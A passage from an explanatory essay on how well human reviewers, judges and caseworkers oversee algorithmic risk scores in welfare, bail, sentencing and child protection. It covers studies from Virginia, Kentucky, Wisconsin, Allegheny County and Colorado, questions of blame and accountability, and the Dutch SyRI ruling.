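Another proposal is to have the reviewer record her own decision before she sees the software's result. The software then can't influence her initial judgement, and any disagreement shows which files to check again. The medical results give this idea some indirect support, since combining opinions works best when people and software make different errors. But neither Wilson and colleagues nor Gaudeul and colleagues asked participants to decide first and then reconsider the same applicants with the AI's advice.

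Whether it helps to have reviewers record a decision before they see the software's output depends on how good that decision is. In the European experiment, professionals who decided alone chose no better than chance and favoured women and Germans. If they had been asked to decide first, they would have recorded a biased guess and might then have felt obliged to defend it. The method also removes most of the savings, because the reviewer has to work through every file as if there were no software.

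### Planting errors and choosing which files to review

An office that tests its clerk with files whose answers it knows has to include correct decisions as well as wrong ones. A clerk who overturns everything would catch every planted error, and the break-even condition depends on how the clerk handles both kinds of decision.

The test also needs enough planted errors to give a reliable estimate. If the clerk catches 8 of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be between 19% and 64%, whereas if she catches 80 of 200, it is probably between 33% and 47%. Planted errors might also keep reviewers attentive when real ones are rare, but the experiments on bias described above didn't test this. The office would need to remove the planted files before anyone acted on them, or an honest claimant could lose her rent money.

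An easier change is to send reviewers fewer files. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline grades. The researchers studied how participants experienced the work, so the workshops don't show which approach catches the most errors.

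Reviewers can do better, however, by checking only the decisions with the lowest confidence scores. Suppose that 300 of the software's 500 errors in 10,000 decisions are among the 1,000 with the lowest scores. If the same reviewer checks only those 1,000, she corrects 120 errors and overturns 35 correct decisions. This reduces the total from 500 errors to 415, whereas reviewing all 10,000 decisions raised it to 775.

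The meta-analysis also gives some support for dividing the work in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that gave separate parts of a task to people and to the AI. On average, the combination did better than either alone (an effect size of 0.22), but with so few results this could easily be chance.

Limiting review to low-confidence decisions works only if they include the software's errors. The hospital software that predicted spending instead of illness could forecast a Black patient's spending with high confidence and still rank her too low. A reviewer who saw only low-confidence forecasts would miss her case, so the office also needs to check a random sample of high-confidence decisions and compare the results between groups.

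## What judges and caseworkers do when they may overrule a score

A reviewer who notices that software is wrong still needs discretion, the authority to depart from the system's output. An official can have either vigilance or discretion without the other. A judge may see that a risk score ignores a defendant's new job and jail him anyway because she dislikes his manner. Another may know nothing about the score's flaws and still be right to override it because the defendant's employer has come to court and offered to drive him to every hearing.

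Unlike the researchers in experiments such as the European Commission's, nobody in a courtroom or a child-protection office knows which choice is best, but the decisions there are real and the officials know their work.

### Rules and exceptions as protection

People who want to protect the weak have defended both strict rules and official discretion. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) traces the case for rules back to Davis, who warned in 1969 that arbitrary official discretion was among the most fundamental flaws of modern democracy. It also cites Lipsky's work on "street-level bureaucracies", agencies whose frontline workers have wide discretion and often use it inconsistently. If the outcome depends on which official handles the case, a claimant who is foreign or bad-tempered has good reason to prefer a rule, because she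 can appeal to it even if the official dislikes her.

The case for discretion starts with people the rule doesn't fit, like the claimant who was looking after the funeral money. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* adds that officials may need to override an algorithm when its data contain errors. Green reports that the Indiana Supreme Court relied on this safeguard in 2010, when it allowed risk scores in sentencing because it trusted the "sound discernment and discretion of trial judges".

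One danger is selective adherence, in which officials follow a score more often for some groups than for others. If a score recommends release for 100 Black and 100 White defendants, and a judge jails 20 of the Black defendants and 10 of the White defendants, her exceptions make the Black defendants twice as likely to be jailed despite the same recommendation.

### Judges who care about more than risk

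In July 2002 Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who would normally go to jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines. The score predicted whether someone would be reconvicted of a felony within three years. The state recommended probation or a shorter jail term for roughly the quarter of defendants with the lowest scores. Judges could ignore this recommendation, and they had a reason to do so that was unrelated to the score's accuracy.

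In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff for recommending diversion. The two groups are nearly alike, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff must come from the recommendation. Defendants who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the defendants recommended for diversion.

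To measure the effect on the whole system, the researchers compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the state adopted the score. Overall incarceration of eligible defendants didn't change, because harsher sentences for people with high scores offset milder ones for people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

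How judges treated young defendants explains much of this. The score counts youth against a defendant because young people reoffend more often, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they think young people are less to blame. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and the length of their sentences by 12%, relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increases would have been 15 points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation.

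A judge who is lenient with a 20-year-old may accurately estimate his risk of reoffending but think he deserves a lighter sentence. A study that measures only reoffending will count her decision as a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac therefore suspect that earlier work, including the New York bail simulation, exaggerated judges' errors and the gains from correcting them. According to the 2024 version of their paper, if judges had strictly followed the scores, incarceration would have fallen overall but young people's sentences would have been longer.

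The same discretion worked against Black defendants in some courts. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across the state, although they couldn't rule out a moderate increase. The gap grew in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient towards White defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Prosecutors may have contributed to this, because most convictions come from guilty pleas and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence.

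### A score as political cover

Virginia also had a score for sex offenders. A high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score left it unchanged. Yet average sentences for rape fell after the state introduced the score.

Stevenson and Doleac hypothesize that judges used low scores to protect themselves from blame. A judge may end up in the newspapers for releasing someone who then commits a serious crime, but probably won't for jailing someone harmless. If the person released had a low score, the judge can say that the state's own assessment supported the decision. Evidence from Kentucky fits this hypothesis.

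Kentucky has used risk scores in bail decisions since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money from defendants with lower scores. The economist Alex Albright used this change to test how recommendations affect judges' decisions. Judges already had the scores, so if recommendations matter only by improving predictions, the new ones should have changed nothing. If they also reduce the consequences a judge faces for being wrong, lenient bail should have become more common only where the state recommended it. According to Albright's slides, lenient bail rose by 50% in those cases.

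Judges departed from the lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same score. Part of the statewide racial gap came from differences between counties. In a 2019 version of the research, Albright found that judges in counties with more White residents followed the recommendations more often. Suppose a judge in a mostly White county follows 90% of them, a judge in a mostly Black county follows 60%, and each treats Black and White defendants alike. Across the two counties, Black defendants would still get lenient bail less often, so telling each judge to be even-handed wouldn't close that gap.

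*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) summarises the Kentucky reform less favourably, noting that it didn't increase the total number of releases. Both findings can be true, because a recommendation may change the kind of bail in borderline cases without changing how many people leave jail. Relying on a score that misrepresents risk can also undermine a judge's legitimacy, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025).

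Public scrutiny before an election can also make judges follow an algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual practice afterwards. The number of defendants who broke the conditions of their release changed little.

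### Whether judges' overrides improve on the algorithm

As in the New York bail simulation, researchers testing judges' overrides must infer what jailed defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues found a way to do so in a study first circulated in 2023. The study uses bail decisions that judges in an American city made from October 2016 onwards, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

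The method relies on cases reaching judges more or less at random, so that every judge sees similar defendants. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each judge receives 1,000 defendants whom the algorithm would release. From the judges who release nearly everyone, the researchers estimate that about 120 of any such 1,000 would commit an offence or miss court if released. One judge releases 800, of whom 80 do so. About 40 of the 200 she jails, or 20%, must then be people who would have done so, which means she picks out riskier defendants than random selection would. Another judge also releases 800, but 96 of them offend or miss court. That leaves only about 24 among the 200 he jails, or 12%, the same rate that random selection would produce.

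*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. That group was only about six people, since the sample had 62 judges, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions.

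These six or so judges are evidence that useful information exists outside the score. But extra information can also mislead. The review reports that the weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct. A court can't easily let only its best judges overrule the algorithm, but it could show the others which facts they overrate.

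Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and co-authors ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to demand cash bail or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. For 30 months from 2017, the trial randomly determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed about 1,900 first arrests and found that seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

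A later paper on the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), shows how randomisation helps with unobserved outcomes. Imagine 1,000 defendants in each group:

| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, later arrested | 100 | 90 |
| Signature bond, not arrested | 700 | 680 |
| Cash bail | 200 | 230 |

Because defendants were assigned at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would be arrested again if released on a signature bond. If one group has ten fewer of these people among those given signature bonds, it must have ten more among those who had to pay cash bail, though nobody can name them. By the same reasoning, 20 more harmless defendants in that group also had to pay. In this made-up case, the score does more harm than good unless missing a future offender is at least twice as bad as demanding money from a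 harmless person.

With the real data, the researchers found that the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made them worse. This contradicts the impression from the study of 62 judges, but the two studies used different algorithms, and one county's judge may be unusually good.

Judges' agreement with a score is weak evidence of its influence on them. *Man and machine* reports that judges who received the Public Safety Assessment followed it 70% of the time, but they might have made many of the same decisions without it. A trial that shows the same judge a score in some cases and not in others can also underestimate the score's effect if she picks up habits from the scored cases and applies them to the rest. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses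 simulations based on the Dane County data to examine how such design choices can distort the results.

### The technical fault in Allegheny County

The best-known evidence from child protection comes from an accident involving the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Since August 2016, staff at Allegheny County's hotline have seen the tool's score, from 1 to 20, when they decide whether to investigate a report of neglect. The tool calculates the score from county records, such as earlier reports and the adults' criminal history. If a child's score for risk of foster placement is 18 or higher, the screener needs a supervisor's approval to drop the report. Investigators never see the score, according to Allegheny County (2024).

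For some time after the launch, database queries wrongly returned zeros for certain facts, so screeners saw wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used this fault, which no ethics committee would have let them create on purpose, to test whether staff followed wrong scores. In a longer 2022 paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova analysed 23,626 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017.

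The screeners paid attention to the tool. After the launch, the share of referrals they investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those whose correct score required a supervisor's approval, and fell from 61% to 49% among the others. The county also offered services to 17% of the families it investigated, up from 14%, which suggests that screeners were getting somewhat better at choosing which families to investigate.

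But they did not follow the tool blindly. When the screen showed too low a score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as in cases with the same correct score and no error. Investigators also offered these families services or reopened a case more often, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified.

The fault didn't affect families at random, which complicates the comparison. Families whose score was too low may have been in more danger than families for whom the same score was correct, and screeners could have responded to that danger without noticing any fault. The study is therefore good evidence that screeners used other information, but weaker evidence that they recognised the errors. They could still look up the correct records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. Someone who has always worked with the score might be less able to work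 without it.

Errors in the other direction were harder to judge because only 41 referrals wrongly triggered the requirement for a supervisor's approval. Screeners investigated these more often, and the investigations led to services less often, which hints at automation bias. Needing a signature to disagree may have influenced the screeners, as it would the clerk in the welfare office.

### Racial gaps with and without the score

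Fogliato and colleagues also examined how the screeners' discretion affected racial disparities by comparing actual decisions with a simulation in which the county simply investigates the highest-scoring cases.

| Share of referrals investigated | With a Black child | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
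| Highest scores only (simulated) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Cheng and co-authors made a similar comparison in 2022. They estimated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-point gap between Black and White children, and that staff reduced it to 9 points. Workers said they made up for the tool's limits by looking at a family's whole situation.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) objects that this exercise is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. The paper compares screening before and after the tool's launch, using 79,725 neglect referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the launch, screeners investigated referrals with Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those with White children. The tool cut this gap by about three points, mostly among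 families with the highest scores. It also cut the racial gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

So the score may have made the screeners fairer, while the screeners were fairer than the score would have been alone. A county deciding whether to buy such a tool needs the first comparison, and one deciding whether to remove its staff needs the second. Cheng's comparison is therefore still relevant to whether human oversight is worthwhile, despite the objection to it.

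The studies disagree on one point: whether the gap changed after the launch. Fogliato and colleagues found no change, but their data covered far fewer referrals and stopped at the end of 2017, and they compared Black children with all others. The 2026 study covers later versions of the tool and controls for more differences between referrals. Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, so independent confirmation would be useful, although the estimates are precise and the method is open to inspection.

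A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, because a county could achieve one by investigating more White families for no reason. To check for this, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of error: investigations that led to no removal, and reports the county dropped about children it later removed. Both fell for Black and White children. But removal is itself the agency's decision, subject to a court's approval, so the measure would not detect prejudice present throughout the system.

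### Trials with hospital records

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided that problem by using hospital records. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomized which families' scores a child-protection agency in Colorado could see. The trial covered 4,681 children and about 170 workers, whereas they note that the Dane County study evaluated only one judge. Teams of about five discussed each report, heard the score if it was available, and then had to agree on whether to investigate.

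Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower. The difference in the index was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the trial is the strongest evidence so far that a score can help officials who are free to ignore it.

The teams investigated the same number of families overall and no more of those with high scores, so following the score does not explain this result. The score summarised a family's history but took no account of the new allegation. A family with a long history could score 20 over a complaint that didn't amount to abuse in law, while a first report of sexual abuse could score very low. Notes from the meetings suggest that workers talked more about what had changed in the family when the history was already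 summarised. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score alone would have, though they had to infer this because no agency could let software decide by itself.

In the trial, the tool also reduced investigations of Black children with low scores, whom workers without the tool had investigated unusually often. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so this result is tentative.

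A similar tool made little difference in another Colorado county. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of Douglas County meetings that covered 207 reports. Workers had access to a score in some of these cases. The study found only two decisions that changed because of it, and one worker said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think." Workers questioned the score only when it disagreed with them, explaining that the tool relied too much on the past or lacked information about the family's circumstances.

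The workers' explanations were often reasonable, because the tool did ignore the current report. But people who criticise a score only when it contradicts them can't learn much from it. In Douglas County, the teams reached a preliminary decision before looking at the score, whereas in the trial by Grimon and Mills they saw it before they deliberated. Having reviewers decide first is a popular remedy for automation bias, but here it may have led them to explain away scores they disagreed with. The researchers observed the meetings soon after the tool was introduced, and the workers knew they were on camera.

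Haim and Vaithianathan found small effects in a large county in the western United States, where a technical limitation let teams see scores only in the morning. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk families, though this reduction faded with time, and had no clear effect on high-risk families. In Northampton County, by contrast, the score affected mainly the highest-risk children. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in which supervisors with the score arranged more services and foster placements for these children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial disparities did not widen.

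### Why offices get different results

An override can improve on a score only if the official knows something the score leaves out. Child-protection workers always do, because they see the new allegation. A judge at a bail hearing may learn little beyond the police report and the defendant's appearance, and may give too much weight to both. This probably explains part of the contrast between Colorado's caseworkers and the 62 judges.

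How people use a score also depends on how much time they have. The teams in Douglas County spent about 12 minutes on each report, enough time to read the history and argue about it. Allegheny County's hotline makes more than 80 decisions a day, and its screeners may not get through all of a family's records. A score that summarises those records can leave them time for other questions, but under heavier pressure they could end up reading only the score.

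Few of these officials find out whether they were right. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Allegheny's screeners learned nothing about what happened to families after their recommendation. Judges may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but never about a jailed one who would not have committed one. This one-sided feedback and the threat of bad publicity lead judges to be cautious whether or not caution is justified.

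Even with complete records, researchers would have trouble deciding which overrides were good. In Virginia, overriding the score for a young defendant is a mistake if sentencing exists only to prevent crime, but correct if sentencing should also reflect blame. Researchers who judge overrides by reoffending or foster placement are using a standard that the officials may not share.

Observational studies also lack some of the information judges had. If a judge released a defendant with a high score because an employer spoke up for him, a researcher who sees only the score and the decision can't tell whether the override was well founded or lucky. In comparisons over time, researchers may also mistake the effect of a new manager or a new law for the effect of the score. According to *Triage Score* (2026), a trial in Utah tries to solve the first problem by recording everything the judges could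 see, so that researchers can compare judges alone, judges with the score, and the score alone.

None of these studies tested officials who may overrule a language model. In the Dane County study, a language model served only as a substitute for the judge. Advice from a model that used the new allegation would be harder to dismiss than a number based on old records, and it would come with written reasons. Caseworkers might therefore change their minds more often than in Douglas County, where they did so twice, but fluent reasons could also persuade them when the model is wrong. An agency could test this by withholding the model's advice in a random half of its cases and tracking what happens to the people in both halves.

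## Who answers for the decision, and oversight of the institution

An agency that tests its software and its caseworkers together can find out how often they make mistakes. It still has to decide who answers for the mistakes that remain, and the easiest person to name is whoever signed the decision.

### A caseworker who approves a wrong flag

Suppose the clerk with two minutes per file approves the suspension of the claimant who was looking after the funeral money. The claimant can't pay her rent and loses her flat. If we ask who is responsible, we may want to know who caused this, who could have prevented it, or who is liable, meaning who has to pay compensation or accept a punishment.

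Many people caused the claimant to lose her payments. She would have kept them if the clerk had refused, if the developers had ignored sudden deposits, or if the manager had set the threshold above her score. Even the neighbours who collected the money helped cause the loss, so causation alone is little help in assigning blame.

Far fewer people could have prevented the suspension. The clerk had the authority to release the payment, but she needed to telephone the claimant first and had no time to do so. Her manager could have given her the time. Raising the limit from two minutes to 45 for all 650 files would take about 466 more hours. At €30 an hour, that would cost €14,000, or less than €30 for each of the 490 honest claimants. If a letter explaining the money had been on top of the file, the clerk could have prevented the suspension in seconds, and some of the blame would be hers.

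Legislatures and courts decide who is liable, and they don't have to choose whoever caused or controlled the harm. A law could make the agency compensate everyone it wrongly suspends, even if nobody was careless, because the agency benefits from the software and can spread the cost. Disciplining the clerk, unlike paying compensation, implies blame, so it is fair only if she could have prevented the error.

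UNESCO's demand that responsibility rest with a person or an existing legal entity is therefore easy to meet formally, since a ministry can always pay. But if only the treasury pays, the manager who chose the two-minute limit loses nothing by keeping it. Someone with power over the system also needs to face consequences, such as having to explain the number of wrongful suspensions to the council.

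### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators can absorb blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. People blame the nearest operator, who had little control over the system, and the technology keeps its reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level. The operators concluded from a misleading reading that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble but had kept the reactor running. Newspapers attributed the accident to human error, meaning error by the operators.

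In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus had begun replacing that type of sensor, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where they mainly monitored the automation. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) raises the same concern about AI, that people need practice to stay competent to oversee a system, but the system now does the work that gave them that practice. A caseworker who has approved a system's flags for five years may no longer know how to investigate one.

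Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but didn't rule out charges against the safety driver.

The operators and pilots did make serious mistakes, and Elish doesn't deny it. She chose famous accidents and studied public perceptions more than legal liability, so her cases can't show how common such misplaced blame is. She also describes a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the press reported the accidents.

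Wrong benefit decisions also tend to be discovered slowly, which may protect caseworkers. The Dutch parliamentary inquiry into the childcare affair blamed officials, lawmakers and judges. In Australia, Robodebt removed most of the officers who might have taken the blame. If a clerk had signed each debt notice, ministers might more easily have called the scheme a failure of individual judgement.

### Green's second objection

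Green fears that laws requiring human oversight put more people in the clerk's position. His argument has five steps.

1. Officials or the public have good reason to distrust an algorithm, because it makes many errors, is biased, or can't respond to individual circumstances.
2. A policy allows an agency to use it anyway, provided that a person oversees its decisions.
3. The person can't reliably catch the errors.
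4. The errors therefore continue, while critics relax because they think someone is checking.
5. When the harm becomes public, the agency's leaders and the vendor blame the overseer, who had little influence over the system.

Green illustrates this blame shifting with the case of a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested solely because of a wrong facial recognition match. All three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and a detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. By Green's account, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If only one match in 25 is right, a match is at best a tip, and the detective should have treated it as one. But the chief could have banned arrests based on a match alone, or stopped using the system. Green would not excuse operators entirely, but he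 thinks the chief and the vendors are more responsible, which seems right.

Agencies can also cite human review to defend a system from criticism before anything goes wrong. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get. When people objected, the service called it merely a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

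The weakest step in Green's argument is the claim that reviewers can't catch the errors. Green wrote in 2022, and later evidence is more mixed. In the Colorado trial, for example, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when child-protection workers saw a score that they were free to ignore. Green also doesn't measure whether critics object less when people review the decisions. In Amsterdam, the council representing people on benefits kept objecting to Smart Check even though investigators were to examine the applications it flagged.

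In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight partly to build trust, so that more people and organisations adopt AI. If the overseers are ineffective, the law will encourage people to trust systems that don't deserve it.

Green has another argument, which applies even when reviewers succeed. He thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be unjust even if every match were correct. A careful reviewer would make such a system more accurate and harder to oppose. This argument applies only to uses that people have separate reasons to reject, and a benefits calculator is probably not one of them.

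### The score in *State v. Loomis*

Green's main legal example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to attempting to flee an officer and operating a car without the owner's consent. His COMPAS scores showed a high risk of reoffending on all three scales. The report containing the scores warned that they were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. When the judge ruled out probation, he nevertheless mentioned the risk tools, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

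Loomis argued that he couldn't check a secret formula, that his score was based on the behaviour of a group, and that it took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. It may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and the judge has to name other factors that independently support the sentence. Each report must also include warnings that the company keeps the weights secret, that scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, that some studies suggest racial bias, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin, and that its makers didn't develop it for sentencing.

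Green thinks the ruling contradicts itself. The score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so if it may not change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge. He adds that the warnings give judges conflicting guidance, because the court praised such tools and also listed reasons to distrust them. A judge who reads that some studies found racial bias still can't tell how much to discount a particular defendant's score.

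The rule is less contradictory than Green suggests. Judges may use the score as one factor in setting conditions such as drug tests, and it could change their decision in a close case. His criticism is stronger against how the court applied the rule. The court relied on the judge's statement that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. The judge said this after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and people can't easily know what they would have decided if they hadn't seen the score.

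The duty to explain doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the record supports any prison term from two to six years, and a high score moves a judge from three years to five. She can truthfully say that the crime and the defendant's history support five years. But the score still added two years, which the court forbids, and nobody could discover this from her explanation.

The case also shows how hard it can be to find anyone who can answer for a score. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe, the tool's maker, had offered to file a brief, but the court refused, even though Abrahamson wrote that it "needed all the help it could get."

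### If the alternative is no review

One reply to Green is that poor review may be better than none, but that depends on what the agency would do without it. Suppose the council is certain to approve the fraud software if a clerk reviews the flags, and the clerk clears 40% of the 490 honest claimants. That leaves 294 wrongful suspensions. Without a clerk, there would be 490 if the council approved the software and none if it refused. Requiring a clerk therefore reduces the expected number of wrongful suspensions only if the council was more than 60% likely (294 ÷ 490) to approve the software without one.

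This calculation leaves out the fraud that the software would catch, but it shows when Green's objection matters. Requiring a moderately good reviewer helps if governments would use these systems anyway, but it can do harm if the promise of a reviewer is what persuades them to use the systems.

Another reply is that a claimant may be owed an answer from a human, whether or not this makes the decision more accurate. Before an agency takes away her rent money, an official should perhaps listen to her, be open to persuasion, and give reasons, even if the result rarely changes. Experiments on error rates can't refute this argument. Green himself accepts Binns's view that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context.

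But this is an argument for a hearing, and the clerk with two minutes doesn't speak to anyone. It would support having an official with enough time and authority to meet claimants who want to be heard. Some claimants would rather have a correct decision quickly, so it makes sense to offer a hearing without making everyone wait for one.

### Proof before use

Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. In the first, an agency must justify its plan in writing before it uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. It begins by checking whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning that no safeguard could make it acceptable, as Green argues of facial recognition and predictive policing. If it doesn't, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness depends on rigorous tests for the specific task and on openness about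 the code and training data. Green would set a higher standard where errors do more harm.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People only |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

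If people will be working with software, the agency has to test them together. Green suggests testing laypeople in a laboratory first, which is quick and cheap, and then the staff who would use the system. The welfare office could give its caseworkers 200 closed files with known answers and show them the software's output for a random half of the files. It would adopt the software only if the caseworkers made fewer mistakes with the output than without it.

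The justification should also include a plan for monitoring the system in use. The office would record how often caseworkers override the software for each group of claimants, and investigate a random sample of cases to estimate how many honest people the software flags in each group. These figures would have shown the gap between immigrants and other claimants.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether the agency may go ahead. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency invites comments and must explain how it responded to them.

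Many governments already require impact assessments, in which an agency describes the harm a system might do and how the agency will limit it. Green found in 2022 that none of the policies he studied required agencies to test how people and software perform together before using a system, or to get public approval. Without those requirements, an assessment may call human review a safeguard without evidence that it works.

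Public approval is a weak protection for people on benefits, because they are usually a minority of voters. Inviting them to comment helps only if officials act on their objections. In Amsterdam, officials carried on with Smart Check despite their objections.

Requiring proof before use can also delay improvements. If caseworkers wrongly suspend 600 people a year and the software would suspend 490, each extra year of testing means 110 more honest claimants lose their payments. Green answers that an agency can reform its work without buying an algorithm. That is true, but his proposal doesn't require those reforms to pass the same test.

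### Institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux, who co-wrote the critique of the AI Act's rule on automation bias, assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. He borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that citizens can trust a democracy because its institutions are built on distrust. Elections, courts and limited terms of office are all designed on the assumption that officials may fail. Laux calls the equivalent for AI "institutionalised distrust" and applies it both to caseworkers who can change a decision before it takes effect and to auditors and appeal bodies that act afterwards.

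He proposes six principles. Agencies should justify their choice of overseers with evidence of competence. Auditors should serve limited terms, so that they don't soften their reports to keep a client. Groups should make some decisions, because several people are harder to corrupt than one. No oversight body should have unlimited powers. People should be able to appeal or sue when oversight fails, and the public should be able to see how overseers work and how well they perform.

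Laux admits that the principles can conflict. An auditor limited to three years may have to leave just as she begins to understand the system. Members of a group can also make each other's errors worse, and if two reviewers disagree, neither can outvote the other. He expects his principles to improve incentives more reliably than they improve competence. They would do little for a clerk who lacks the time to telephone a claimant, but they would require the agency to publish how many planted errors she missed.

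### SyRI in court

The case of the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI shows that a court can examine an automated system as a whole. SyRI allowed tax offices, municipalities and benefit agencies to pool up to 17 categories of personal data. It gave people points for risk indicators and marked anyone whose total exceeded a cut-off. In one official example, the indicators were having several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles in a short time. Analysts checked for false positives before issuing a risk report. Agencies could keep a report for two years without telling the person it concerned.

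On 5 February, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to process personal data. But the state had kept the risk model secret, arguing that citizens could otherwise adjust their behaviour. The judges couldn't verify the state's claim that SyRI used a simple decision tree. They considered the analysts' check insufficient, because the public didn't know how the analysts made the final selection either.

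The court also found that no independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began. The advisory group that looked at projects consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice wasn't binding. The state had carried out a privacy impact assessment for the legislation, but not for each of the five projects the court knew of. That assessment predated the GDPR, and the judges couldn't tell whether it met the GDPR's standard.

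Individual appeals would hardly have exposed these faults. People under suspicion found it nearly impossible to challenge an investigation without knowing how the model worked, according to Human Rights Watch (2020). Civil society organisations won the case without having to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged a particular person. Alston said the ruling was one of the first anywhere to stop welfare authorities from using technology in this way, according to Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020).

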